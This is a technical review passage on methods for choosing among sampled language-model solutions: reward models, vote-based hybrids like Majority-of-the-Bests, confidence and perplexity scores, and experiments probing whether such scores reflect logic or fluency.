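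### Why rewards become less reliable

Reward models often fail on solutions unlike those in their training data. Kang and colleagues describe them as task-specific and highly sensitive to the base model. The results with Qwen3-8B fit this description. Math-Shepherd, which predates the spread of long reasoning traces, did hardly better than random choice on them.

Selecting the highest-scoring solution can also become less accurate as the pool grows. Cobbe and colleagues found that their verifier's accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell, probably because larger pools contain more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2026) selected the solution with the highest reward from AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. On AIME 2024, accuracy tended to fall as they increased the pool from 100 to 2,000 samples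 from Qwen3-4B.

They explain this with a bound on the reward model's error. Suppose the squared error, averaged over the generator's answers, is at most ε². An answer with probability q contributes q times its squared error to that average, so its error can be as large as ε/√q. With ε = 0.1, the reward for an answer with probability 25% can be off by at most 0.2. For an answer with probability 1%, it can be off by 1, which is the whole range from the worst reward to the best. A reward model can therefore be accurate on average but badly wrong about rare answers, and a larger pool contains more rare answers.

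The bound describes only the worst case, but an experiment in the same paper suggests that rewards for rare answers are often wrong. On MATH500, with 500 samples per problem, choosing the answer with the highest average reward was right for 83.6% of the problems. Discarding answers that made up less than 0.3% of the samples raised accuracy to 86.0%. This threshold removes only answers that appeared once.

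When a reward model selects the answer, the result can also depend partly on chance. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often best-of-64 selection would succeed on each of 500 mathematics problems if repeated with new samples. For about 175 problems, the success rate was between 10% and 90%. On one of them, Qwen2.5-3B was right 30% of the time with a single sample, and selection by reward was right at most 80% of the time, however many samples it chose from.

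### Combining rewards with votes

If selection by reward usually finds the right answer but not always, repeating it and taking a vote should help. Sampling a new pool for each repetition would be expensive, so Rakhsha and colleagues reuse one pool of N candidates. Their method, Majority-of-the-Bests (MoB), works as follows:

1. Score every candidate with the reward model.
2. Draw m candidates at random from the pool, allowing repeats, and record the answer of the one with the highest reward.
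3. Repeat the second step many times, for example 10,000, and return the answer that won most often.

Each draw must be smaller than the pool. With m = N, the top candidate appears in about 63% of the draws and wins all of those draws, so the method would always return the same answer as best-of-N. Setting m to the square root of N works well, as does a procedure that picks m for each question.

Suppose there are nine candidates. The one with the highest reward gives answer A, the next three give B and the last five give C. Selection by reward returns A, and plain voting returns C. MoB repeatedly draws three candidates with replacement and records the answer of the one with the highest reward. That answer is B 53% of the time, A 30% and C 17%, so MoB returns B.

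A program can also calculate these shares exactly. The candidate at rank r wins with probability

((N − r + 1)/N)^m − ((N − r)/N)^m

For large pools, this is nearly proportional to (N − r + 1)^(m−1). MoB is therefore almost the same as the rank-weighted voting of Kang and colleagues, with rewards in place of self-certainty and p = m − 1. But MoB's weights are far more unequal. With m = 11, p is 10, whereas the best p for self-certainty on MATH was 1.2. In a pool of 128 candidates, MoB then gives the top candidate about 900 times the weight of one in the middle. More unequal weights make sense if rewards indicate correctness better than self-certainty does.

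The table gives accuracy on MATH500 in per cent, with 128 candidates. ArmoRM and GRM are general reward models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. In the column for summed rewards, each answer's score is the sum of the rewards of all candidates with that answer.

| Reward model and generator | Voting | Highest reward | Summed rewards | MoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, Llama-3.1-8B | 60.65 | 51.55 | 62.90 | 62.90 |
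| ArmoRM, Gemma-2-9B | 52.90 | 52.20 | 53.85 | 56.15 |
| ArmoRM, Qwen2.5-3B | 66.40 | 60.60 | 67.10 | 68.50 |
| GRM, Llama-3.1-8B | 60.65 | 56.65 | 63.55 | 64.30 |
| GRM, Gemma-2-9B | 52.90 | 54.95 | 56.15 | 57.45 |
| GRM, Qwen2.5-3B | 66.40 | 63.95 | 67.45 | 69.95 |

Selecting by reward alone scored lower than voting in five of the six rows, by up to nine points. But the same rewards improved the vote in every row, and MoB beat plain voting by 3.2 points on average. Weighting votes by self-certainty gained at most 0.7 points on MATH with the same Llama model. The samples and problem sets differ, but rewards seem to improve a vote more than confidence does, even when the reward model is too unreliable to select answers by itself.

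Summing the rewards is riskier than ranking by them. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, summing GRM's rewards scored 54.90% with Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 76.20% for plain voting and 77.40% for MoB. This is possibly because some rewards are negative, and a vote with a negative reward lowers its answer's total. MoB avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the rewards.

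MoB is correct only if the right answer wins more draws than any other. If the generator rarely finds the right answer but the reward model reliably recognises it, best-of-N selection does better because it considers the whole pool at once. MoB beat best-of-N selection in 25 of 30 combinations of generator, reward model and benchmark.

Di and colleagues combine the two signals in a different order. Their method, Best-of-Majority, first discards every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold, and returns the remaining answer with the highest average reward. This removes rare answers, on which the reward model may be most mistaken. In the example with nine candidates, a threshold of two votes removes A, and B then has a higher average reward than C.

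On MATH500, the best threshold gave an accuracy of 87.4%, compared with 86.4% for plain voting, a gain of five problems. The researchers tested several thresholds on the same problems, so the best result may be partly due to luck. The method's main advantage is stability. On AIME 2024, it beat both voting and choosing the answer with the highest reward once there were at least 200 samples, and it lost little accuracy as the pool grew to 2,000. However, it can never return a correct answer that falls below the threshold.

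*Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) presents two more hybrids. One keeps the majority answer when the vote is clear and otherwise uses a process reward model to choose. The other combines an answer's average reward with its frequency. With 128 samples on MATH, both beat plain voting and voting based on the process reward model alone. In two of three settings on GSMPlus, a harder variant of GSM8K, they did no better than the reward model because plain voting was much less accurate there and contributed little.

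### Access and cost

Many developers cannot choose freely among these methods. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ahmadpour, Meighani et al., 2025) tested models that answer questions about images, but could compute log-likelihoods only for the open ones. For the closed models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, it had to use voting or have another model grade the answers. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, Gemini scored 85.8% with grading and 84.4% with voting, while GPT-4o mini scored 72.5% with grading and 68.3% with voting.

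Some interfaces return probabilities for only a few tokens at each position. This can be enough for perplexity or DeepConf, but self-certainty needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary. TrajSelector needs the generator's hidden states, so in practice developers must run the generator themselves.

How much computation a reward model adds depends on its size relative to the generator. The computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, whether a model reads the text or writes it. An 8-billion-parameter reward model therefore about doubles the computation for an 8-billion-parameter generator. Grading Gemma-2-9B's candidates with the 72-billion-parameter LMUnit takes about eight times as much computation as writing them, so writing and grading six candidates takes about as much as writing 54. The difference in time is smaller because a model can read many tokens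 at once but has to write them one by one.

| Selector | Access to the generator | Comparable final answers | Extra model or computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood or perplexity | Probability of each sampled token | Not needed | Almost none |
| PiCSAR | Probabilities of the trace and of a given answer | Only a readable answer | One more scoring run per candidate |
| Self-certainty | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | Not needed | Almost none |
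| DeepConf | Probabilities of the top tokens | Needed | Almost none; stopping traces early saves tokens |
| Majority voting | Text only | Needed | None |
| Prefix consistency | Ability to cut and continue a trace | Needed | Writing the last quarter of each trace again |
| Larger model's likelihood | Text only | Not needed | A larger model with accessible token probabilities |
| Outcome or process reward model | Text only | Not needed | A trained model that reads every candidate |
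| Verifier that writes out its checks | Text only | Not needed | A trained model that writes about every candidate |
| TrajSelector | Hidden states | Not needed | A small scorer trained for the generator |
| MoB or Best-of-Majority | Text only | Needed | A reward model |

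## Whether the scores respond to logic or to fluency

A confidence score or a reward model can pick a correct solution without responding to its logic, for example if correct solutions tend to be shorter or use more familiar wording. Leang and colleagues found that correct solutions tend to score higher on both of PiCSAR's terms, but a score that measures only fluency could produce the same pattern. Such a score would still rank a fluent argument highly if one of its steps were wrong.

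### Damaging the links between steps

Kim and Kim tested this in *Reasoning or Fluency?* (January 2026). They sampled 10 candidates per question from a Qwen, a Llama and a Phi model on five benchmarks: MATH500, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond, LogiQA and AR-LSAT, a set of 230 logic problems from the US law school admission test. They then disrupted the scoring in several ways and ranked the candidates again by mean log-probability, self-certainty or entropy:

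- **Hiding earlier steps.** The scoring model computes the probabilities of each step's tokens without access to the steps before it.
- **Hiding the question too.** The scoring model has only the step itself.
- **Using a small scorer.** A model with 0.5 billion parameters computes the probabilities.
- **Shuffling.** The sentences of a trace appear in random order.
- **Paraphrasing.** Another model rewrites each sentence in different words but keeps its meaning.
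- **Truncation.** The program scores only the beginning of each trace.

The damage changes neither the final answers nor the oracle accuracy. A score that depends on how one step follows from another should therefore select correct solutions less often after the damage. If its selection accuracy doesn't change, the score must depend on something the damage left intact.

Suppose a solution first calculates that there are 96 pens, and the next step says that half of the 86 pens are blue, so 43 are blue. The arithmetic in the second step is correct, so a scorer can detect the mistake only by comparing it with the first step. If the first step is hidden, 86 is about as plausible as 96. But if the second step had said that half of 96 is 46, a scorer could detect the error from that step alone. Hiding earlier steps therefore removes evidence about whether the steps agree with each other, but not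 about errors within a step.

Two of the other interventions, paraphrasing and using a small scorer, do not really test logic. Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps the reasoning, so a score that responds to logic should remain stable. A small scorer leaves the text unchanged and would select solutions less accurately if the task required a strong model, but stable accuracy could also mean that the small model can detect good reasoning well enough.

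### Results that disagree

Kim and Kim conclude that confidence scores are largely insensitive to the links between reasoning steps. In one set of their results, hiding earlier steps lowered accuracy on average by 1.79 points for Qwen, 2.32 for Llama and 0.24 for Phi. Individual results changed much more. In one comparison, Qwen's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 52.02% to 32.83%, or 38 fewer correct answers out of 198.

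The text gives different figures for Phi, a decrease of 6.9% with earlier steps hidden and 6.57% with the question hidden too. Phi's accuracy also reportedly fell by more than 10% on GPQA-Diamond and LogiQA. These losses are hard to reconcile with an average of 0.24 points.

The figures for the small scorer and for shuffling also conflict. The table shows the change in average accuracy, in percentage points. Its appendix rows average the three confidence scores, which the appendix lists separately.

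| Intervention and set of results | Qwen | Llama | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small scorer, first set | −5.08 | −3.68 | −1.61 |
| Small scorer, second set | −0.67 | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| Small scorer, appendix | −2.44 | −1.53 | −0.89 |
| Shuffling, second set | −0.26 | −0.04 | +1.08 |
| Shuffling, appendix | −0.31 | −2.12 | −1.28 |

Neither intervention seems to matter in the second set, but in the appendix both lower accuracy for all three models. The largest loss from shuffling there is for Phi on MATH500, where the accuracy of log-likelihood selection fell from 49.00% to 42.60%.

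The accuracies differ even more than the changes. Before any damage, Qwen scores 36.13% on GSM8K in the second set and about 96% in the appendix. On AR-LSAT, the corresponding scores are 21.73% and at least 80%. The appendix figure is more plausible for GSM8K, since Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 80% of those questions right with a single readable answer. If the appendix is right, the main text understates the effect of shuffling.

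### The missing baseline

Even if the figures were consistent, the experiment would lack a control, because Kim and Kim compare accuracy before and after the damage but do not report single-sample accuracy, the accuracy of a randomly chosen candidate. Suppose that a random candidate is right 50% of the time, and that selection by a confidence score is right 52% of the time before the damage and 51% after it. The one-point loss is half of what the score contributed. If selection by the undamaged score were also right 50% of the time, the score would have contributed nothing for the damage to remove, and unchanged accuracy would not show what the score responds to.

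This concern is realistic because selecting by perplexity gained less than three points over a single response in most of Kang and colleagues' tests and often lost accuracy in PiCSAR's. A loss of one or two points could therefore erase most or all of the benefit. The test of PiCSAR with a separate scoring model had a similar weakness, because the replaced term had little influence on which response was chosen.

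Kim and Kim state that accuracy after the damage stays well above random selection. They cite Phi's average accuracy of 23.9% on GPQA-Diamond as an example, but this is below the 25% expected from guessing.

The paraphrasing and truncation tests use only Qwen on MATH500, where accuracy has little room to fall. With unaltered candidates, selection is right about 94% of the time in the second set and 96% to 98% in the appendix, so most candidates for most questions must be correct, and almost any selector would do well. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, or one problem out of 500, for both self-certainty and log-likelihood.

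The meaning of the truncation result also depends on whether the length limits are in tokens or characters. Kim and Kim report that scoring the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens of a trace works about as well as scoring all of it. They treat this as a short prefix because the average output is about 22,000 characters long, but 22,000 characters of English are only about 5,500 tokens. A limit of 10,000 tokens would therefore leave the average trace complete, while a limit of 10,000 characters would remove more than half of it. Under either reading, accuracy with log-likelihood and entropy fell as the scored part grew longer. Loops and long detours late in a trace could explain this, since they distort an average over all tokens.

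A better version of the test would use only questions with both correct and incorrect candidates, and compare the within-question AUROC before and after the damage with the chance level of 0.5. If the AUROC stayed at 0.60 after the sentences were shuffled, for example, the score's information would not come from sentence order.

### The same kind of test on reward models

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) damaged the input of reward models in similar ways, and they did report the accuracy of a single response. They removed the question, removed half of the solution's steps, or paired solutions with the wrong question. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over MATH500, GSM8K, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. The Llama generator has 1 billion parameters and wrote 8 candidates per question, and the Qwen generator, a mathematics model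 with 7 billion parameters, wrote 16.

| Input to the reward model | Llama, outcome model | Llama, process model | Qwen, process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (single response) | 24.8 | 24.8 | 64.4 |
| Complete | 35.2 | 33.0 | 66.5 |
| Question removed | 32.2 | 31.1 | 66.1 |
| First half of steps removed | 32.2 | 30.8 | 65.5 |
| Second half of steps removed | 32.6 | 29.7 | 64.6 |
| Wrong question | 24.0 | 23.2 | 65.4 |

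The first row is needed to interpret the others. For Qwen, the reward model had gained only 2.1 points over a single response, and removing the second half of the steps lost 1.9 of them, about 90% of the gain. For Llama with the outcome reward model, removing the question lost 3.0 points out of a gain of 10.4, so more than two thirds of the gain remained.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is internally consistent more than whether it answers the question. The results without the question support this only in part, because a typical solution repeats the important numbers and states what it is calculating, so a reader could often reconstruct the question from it. With the wrong question, the whole gain disappeared for Llama and about half of it disappeared for Qwen. So the reward models must use the question when they have it, at least enough to detect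 that a solution belongs to a different problem.

The Llama outcome model also kept three quarters of its selection gain without the second half of the solution, even though that half normally contains the final answer. Its scores may have reflected how promising the approach was, or signs of quality that run through the whole text, such as careful notation. Removing steps can't show which explanation is right. Inserting a false step into an otherwise correct solution would be a more direct test, because it would break the logic while barely changing the fluency.

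Kim and Kim's experiment doesn't include the wrong-question test, which would be easy to run on confidence scores. If likelihood still picked the correct solutions when they were paired with the wrong questions, it could hardly be measuring whether a solution fits its problem.

### A score meant to isolate the links

Kim and Kim also propose a score that should depend more on the links between steps. It subtracts part of the damaged score from the original:

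contrastive score = R − α × R′

Here R is a confidence score such as self-certainty, R′ is the same score with earlier steps hidden, and α is usually 0.5. The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of each sentence's fluency and leave the contribution of the context.

For example, suppose trace A has a mean log-probability of −0.20 with the context and −0.90 without it, and trace B has −0.15 and −0.40. B has the better original score. With α = 0.5, A scores −0.20 + 0.45 = 0.25 and B scores −0.15 + 0.20 = 0.05. A now ranks higher because its steps depend more on what came before.

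However, a sentence can be predictable from its context without following logically from it. A sentence that repeats an earlier one is almost certain in context but may be unlikely by itself. Looping sentences with a mean log-probability of −0.01 in context and −0.90 alone would score 0.44, more than either trace above. With log-likelihood as R, the contrastive score could therefore favour repetitive text more strongly than perplexity does.

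R and R′ also weight tokens differently. R averages over tokens, while R′ averages the scores of the steps, so a short step has as much influence as a long one. If a 10-token step has a mean of −0.5 and a 90-token step has −0.1, the average over tokens is −0.14 and the average over steps is −0.30. Some of the difference between R and R′ therefore comes from the change in weighting, not from hidden context. The change in weighting also affects the tests in which Kim and Kim hid earlier steps.

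Kim and Kim's results offer no good reason to replace self-certainty with the contrastive score, although they report that the contrastive score selects better. In their second set of results, it averages 39.11% without damage, compared with 38.72% for self-certainty, and is ahead on three of five benchmarks. In their first set, it is behind on all five. In the appendix, self-certainty averages 58.6% over the three models and five benchmarks, while its contrastive version averages 55.3% or 55.4%, depending on how the program hides the context. A separate test of α gives 57.9% at 0.5 and 58.6% at zero, where the method is plain self-certainty.

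A second argument for the contrastive score is that it falls more than self-certainty after shuffling or when a small model does the scoring. The text gives decreases of 0.17 points for shuffling and 1.44 for the small scorer, but these figures match the gap between the two scores after each change. In the accompanying table, the contrastive score falls by 1.0 and 4.0 points, and self-certainty falls by 0.5 and 2.2. The contrastive score is more sensitive by this measure, but a selector that does worse with a weaker scoring model is useful only if it does better with the original one.

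In every set of results in Kim and Kim's study, selection usually works almost as well after interventions that should badly disrupt a chain of reasoning. This supports a fairly modest conclusion, that much of whatever the scores contribute on these benchmarks probably does not depend on the order of the steps. The contribution could reflect fluency or errors within single steps, or it could be so small that its source hardly matters.

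### Whether confident traces are better reasoned

A more direct approach is to have a judge read the traces that a confidence score selects. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, using nine open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and six benchmarks covering mathematics, science and everyday knowledge. They sampled 16 traces per question and measured each trace's confidence as the average probability of its least likely 10% of tokens. GPT-4o-mini then rated traces from 1 to 5 for internal consistency, logical flow, usefulness of the steps and factual grounding. The researchers averaged the four ratings and converted the result to a 0 to 100 scale.

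They also had ten people rate 500 traces. The judge's ratings were within one point of the human ones 78% of the time. Two raters choosing at random from five grades would be that close 52% of the time, so the rank correlation of 0.73 is stronger evidence that the judge's ratings follow human opinion.

The most relevant experiment compares traces for the same question. For each combination of model and benchmark, Pathak and colleagues took 50 questions and had GPT-4o-mini rate the most confident trace and one drawn at random from the other 15. The table gives the average ratings.

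| Model | Most confident trace | Random trace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 69.9 | 62.3 | +7.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.2 | 79.2 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.5 | 70.0 | +3.5 |
| Phi-4 | 78.7 | 76.5 | +2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3 | 61.6 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 70.9 | 74.4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 | 73.2 | −9.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 29.4 | 41.8 | −12.3 |
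| Phi-4-Reasoning | 60.6 | 74.0 | −13.4 |

Selecting the most confident trace gave better reasoning than selecting one at random for four models and worse reasoning for five. Across all nine, the most confident trace scored 2.6 points lower on average. This experiment includes a random baseline, which Kim and Kim's lacks, and it shows that high confidence does not generally indicate good reasoning.

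Repetition explains at least part of the worst result. In one problem, Frank finishes a 249-page book in three days, and the task is to find how many pages he reads per day. Phi-4-Reasoning correctly divided 249 by 3 to get 83, then spent about 8,600 characters repeating that it would produce the final answer. The trace was at the 96th percentile for confidence, but the judge gave it the lowest grade for logical flow and usefulness.

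Averaging only the least likely 10% of tokens does not prevent this. Suppose a solution has 400 tokens, and the 40 least likely have an average probability of 0.30 while the rest average 0.95. Its confidence is 0.30. If the model then adds 3,600 nearly certain tokens in a loop, the least likely 10% consists of all 400 original tokens, and confidence rises to about 0.89.

A trace that loops after a correct solution is badly written, but the solution may still be sound. The low ratings for Phi-4-Reasoning therefore reflect both poor logic and the loops. Cutting off the loops before rating the traces would separate the two. The judge also received the correct answer, so some of the differences in the table may reflect whether the traces were right rather than how well they were reasoned.

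Models with similar accuracy can nevertheless differ in reasoning quality. When the researchers pooled the traces from all questions in a benchmark and kept the most confident 10%, Phi-4-Reasoning's were right 79.3% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's 77.1%, but their average ratings for reasoning were 69.7 and 88.5. The researchers call this average rating the Filtered Reasoning Score (FRS) and propose it as a way to compare models. Replacing their confidence measure with the mean log-probability gave almost the same ranking of the nine models (a correlation of 0.98), so the FRS results are not specific to their measure. They didn't repeat the same-question comparison with the mean log-probability.

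They suggest that developers use FRS to check in advance whether selecting by confidence will improve a model's reasoning. Across the 54 combinations of model and benchmark, FRS had a correlation of 0.49 with the difference in quality between the most confident trace and a random one. The correlation was 0.37 when Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the traces in the comparison. Accuracy had no significant correlation with the difference. But FRS measures the quality of confident traces, and the difference is calculated partly from that same quality, so some correlation is built in. A developer who already has the judge could run the same-question comparison on a sample of questions instead.

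Loops can also be a problem for process reward models. When Pathak and colleagues used Math-Shepherd to rate all traces for the four mathematics benchmarks, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked first among the nine models, whereas it ranked eighth by FRS. They attribute this to the repeated steps, each of which is valid when judged alone. However, the two rankings also used different traces, since FRS covers only confident ones. When the researchers restricted Math-Shepherd to the confident traces and used its score for the last step, the correlation between the rankings rose from 0.15 to 0.78.

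## Conditions under which likelihood tracks correctness

Whether likelihood helps select the correct solution depends on the task as well as the model. The clearest contrast between tasks comes from a study that used the same model and likelihood score on several kinds of questions.

### Edited facts and different answers

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) mainly tests detectors that use a model's hidden states, with likelihood as a baseline. For each multiple-choice question, the baseline chose the option whose tokens had the highest mean log-probability under Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning. This tests how well likelihood ranks answers to the same question, but the options came from the benchmarks, not from sampling the model, and they contain no reasoning traces.

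Eight of the benchmarks test reasoning about subjects such as school science, everyday objects and social situations. In the three FACTOR sets, the model must pick the true continuation of a text, and each wrong option changes one fact in the true one. In VitaminC, the model must judge whether a piece of evidence supports a claim.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The linear probe uses the hidden state at one layer, the motion detector uses the changes between layers, and the full detector adds limited information about the states themselves. The researchers trained each detector on one reasoning benchmark at a time and averaged the results.

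| Benchmark | Linear probe | Motion detector | Full detector | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight reasoning benchmarks | 59.5 | 64.7 | 73.1 | 55.1 |
| FACTOR-wiki | 30.0 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.9 |
| FACTOR-news | 31.2 | 44.9 | 58.2 | 72.3 |
| FACTOR-expert | 55.5 | 50.8 | 69.5 | 74.6 |
| VitaminC | 62.3 | 57.6 | 67.1 | 65.1 |

Likelihood was the weakest method on reasoning and the best on all three FACTOR sets. The detectors were at a disadvantage on FACTOR because they were trained only on reasoning questions. But even probes trained on the FACTOR sets scored below likelihood, reaching 52.6% on FACTOR-wiki and 61.5% on FACTOR-news. A probe trained on VitaminC reached 89.0% on that set.

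The reason is probably that the options in FACTOR share nearly all their words. Suppose two continuations differ only in whether they date a treaty to 1815 or 1851. Their style, layout and length are the same, so the difference in likelihood comes from the date and its effect on the words that follow. In a science question, a wrong option that is a common phrase can be more probable than a correct one that is a rare technical term. HellaSwag, one of the eight reasoning benchmarks, also asks for the continuation of a text. Likelihood scored 79.0% there and 45.4% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, although both have four options.

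Length does not seem to explain the result. The researchers also tried the total log-probability, which penalises long options, and likelihood still beat the detectors on FACTOR.

Sampled reasoning traces are more like the science options than the FACTOR ones, because two traces for the same question usually differ in wording, order and length. Likelihood should work better when the candidates are nearly the same except on the point being judged. This would fit Chegini and Feizi's finding that a large model's likelihood was far more useful for choosing the next 20 tokens of a solution than for ranking finished solutions.

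### The perplexity of an explanation

A developer can also have a model compare the candidates and then measure the perplexity of its explanation for the choice. Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *ReThinker*, used this approach on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Their system produces five candidates per question and then selects one as follows:

1. A model reads the candidates, picks one and explains its choice.
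2. The program computes the perplexity of that explanation.
3. If the perplexity is high, the model chooses again, with its earlier choices and their perplexities in the prompt. It can do this several times.
4. If the choices disagree, the model makes a final decision among the candidates it has picked before.

Tang and colleagues tested the parts of this procedure on 500 questions with Huawei's OpenPangu model. At least one candidate was correct for 216 questions. The first choice was right for 141, repeated choices without perplexity for 147, and repeated choices with perplexity for 150. Changing the order of the candidates between rounds raised the total to 153.

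Perplexity added three correct answers, or 0.6 percentage points. A separate comparison by round shows a larger gap after the third round, with 150 correct answers using perplexity and 143 without it. The count without perplexity went up and down between rounds, so the size of the gain depends on the round at which one stops.

Most of the selector's benefit came from reading the candidates. The solvable questions had 2.6 correct candidates on average, so a random choice would have been right for about 112 questions, compared with 141 for the first choice. The experiment lacks a control with shuffled perplexities in the prompt, so it is unclear whether the model used the perplexities or just benefited from a different prompt.

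Tang and colleagues report that correct choices had lower perplexity than incorrect ones. Their comparison appears to pool all questions, so it is better evidence for using perplexity to decide which questions need another round than for using it to rank candidates within a question. They also computed perplexity on the text of the explanation, not on the candidates themselves.

### Copied text in search agents

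A search agent is a language model that finds and reads documents before answering. The documents are in its context, so it can copy names, dates and phrases from them. Copied tokens have high likelihood, whether or not the document is relevant to the question.

In *Beyond Confidence*, Kook, So and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes confidence less useful for choosing among an agent's attempts. They tested five models on four benchmarks, with eight attempts per question, and had another model grade the answers. They weighted each vote by DeepConf's score for the attempt's least confident 1,024-token window, without filtering any votes out.

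Their most detailed analysis covers Tongyi-DeepResearch, a model built for search, on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark with a fixed collection of documents. Copied tokens had a mean log-probability 0.50 higher than other tokens, which makes them about 1.65 times as probable. In the median attempt, 93% of the tokens counted as copied.

That percentage overstates copying. A token counted as copied if its letters appeared anywhere in the retrieved text, even inside a longer word, so common words would mostly qualify by chance. The remaining tokens are more likely to be rare words, which tend to have lower probabilities anyway. The gap persisted when Kook and colleagues removed function words or kept only long tokens, but those checks don't fully separate the effect of copying from that of word frequency. The gap ranged from 0.04 to 0.69 across models and benchmarks.

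The important measurement for selection is the share of variation in confidence that lies between attempts at the same question, which fell from 0.39 to 0.20 as the proportion of copied tokens rose. If all eight attempts have nearly the same score, a weighted vote is almost the same as an unweighted one.

Two experiments test whether copying causes this. In the first, the researchers recomputed DeepConf's score without the copied tokens for ten combinations of model and benchmark. If copying flattened the scores, removing those tokens should make the scores for attempts at the same question differ more. The table gives five of the ten results. The AUROC apparently pools all questions, and the share is the proportion of the variation in scores that lies within questions.

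| Model and benchmark | AUROC, all tokens | AUROC, copied tokens removed | Share, all tokens | Share, copied tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS, HotpotQA | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| GLM, FRAMES | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek, GAIA | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Tongyi, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

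The share rose in eight of the ten cases, but the AUROC fell in nine. Voting accuracy rose in two cases, stayed the same in three and fell in five. The copied tokens therefore contained most of the information about correctness, and removing them did not fix the score.

The increase in the share is weaker evidence than it looks. Removing 80% or 90% of the tokens makes the scores noisier, which alone would make attempts at the same question differ more. Removing the same number of tokens at random would have tested this. The share fell in two cases, one of which is the main example of the flattening effect, the Tongyi model on BrowseComp-Plus. The two of the ten cases with the least copying have among the flattest scores, although differences between the models could hide an effect of copying.

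In the second experiment, the researchers computed the log-probabilities of the same answer tokens twice for each of 100 attempts, once with the retrieved documents in the context and once with a short placeholder instead of each document. Without the documents, the mean log-probability fell by 0.221 for copied tokens and by 0.106 for other tokens. The drop was larger for copied tokens in 82 of the 100 attempts.

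This is better evidence that documents raise the probability of the tokens copied from them, since the words are the same in both conditions. It does not show that the increase reduces the differences in score between attempts. If the documents raised the scores of correct attempts more than those of wrong ones, copying could even help select the correct attempts.

A direct test suggests that picking the most confident attempt helps little here. With eight attempts by the Tongyi model, a random attempt was right 59.2% of the time and the most confident one 60.7%. Plain voting reached 67.3%, confidence-weighted voting 70.0% and the oracle 86.7%. Going from four attempts to eight slightly lowered the accuracy of the most confident attempt, from 61.5% to 60.7%.

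Kook and colleagues propose an alternative that uses no token probabilities. For each attempt, they take the retrieved document that best matches the final report and weight the attempt by the share of the report's words that appear in that document. On the same attempts, choosing the one with the highest overlap gave the right answer 69.3% of the time, and voting weighted by overlap did so 74.0% of the time. Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark in the main experiment, weighting votes by overlap improved on plain voting by an average of 3.3 points, compared with 0.9 for weighting by confidence.

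Selecting by overlap also produces errors: on BrowseComp-Plus, the method missed an available correct answer on 26 questions. In 24 of them, a wrong attempt had found documents on the right topic but drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

### Choosing actions on websites

Web agents choose between actions, such as clicking a button or typing into a form, many times in one task. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* sampled several actions from GPT-OSS-120B at each step and used either a plain vote or DeepConf to choose one. The selector therefore compared only actions that responded to the same page. However, the paper measured success only for the whole task.

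On WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks, DeepConf scored 43.8% and plain voting scored 43.2% with ten actions per step, a difference of about one task. DeepConf's score is also the best of nine settings. With five actions per step, its whole-trace average scored 42.0%, compared with 42.4% for voting.

The same version of DeepConf beat voting on two other benchmarks, but on the one with longer tasks it did worse than sampling a single action. Online-Mind2Web tasks average about 17 steps. With ten actions per step, DeepConf scored 20.0% and voting 17.9%, but the agent scored 22.6% when it sampled only one action and used no selector. On GoBrowse, where tasks usually take four to six steps, DeepConf scored 90.3% with 20 actions per step, compared with 87.8% for voting.

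The researchers suggest that confidence works better on shorter, easier tasks. They used only one model, and their comparison cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. They also did not test whether copied page text affected the scores.

Disagreement between the sampled actions was more useful. When the researchers let a language model choose between the actions only if the vote was close, success on WebArena-Lite averaged 45.6% over the thresholds they tried. The best threshold gave 47.9%, but they selected it using the same tasks on which they measured success.

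### Effects of training

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers changes a model's probabilities directly. In a common method called GRPO, the model answers a training question several times, and each answer receives a reward R, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (R − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

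If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. Because training compares answers to the same question, it should strengthen the link between probability and correctness that selection depends on, at least on the training questions.

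But the update applies to every token in a successful trace, including its style and any faulty step that didn't affect the answer. The model may therefore assign higher likelihood to a style that often accompanies correct answers, even on questions where the answer is wrong.

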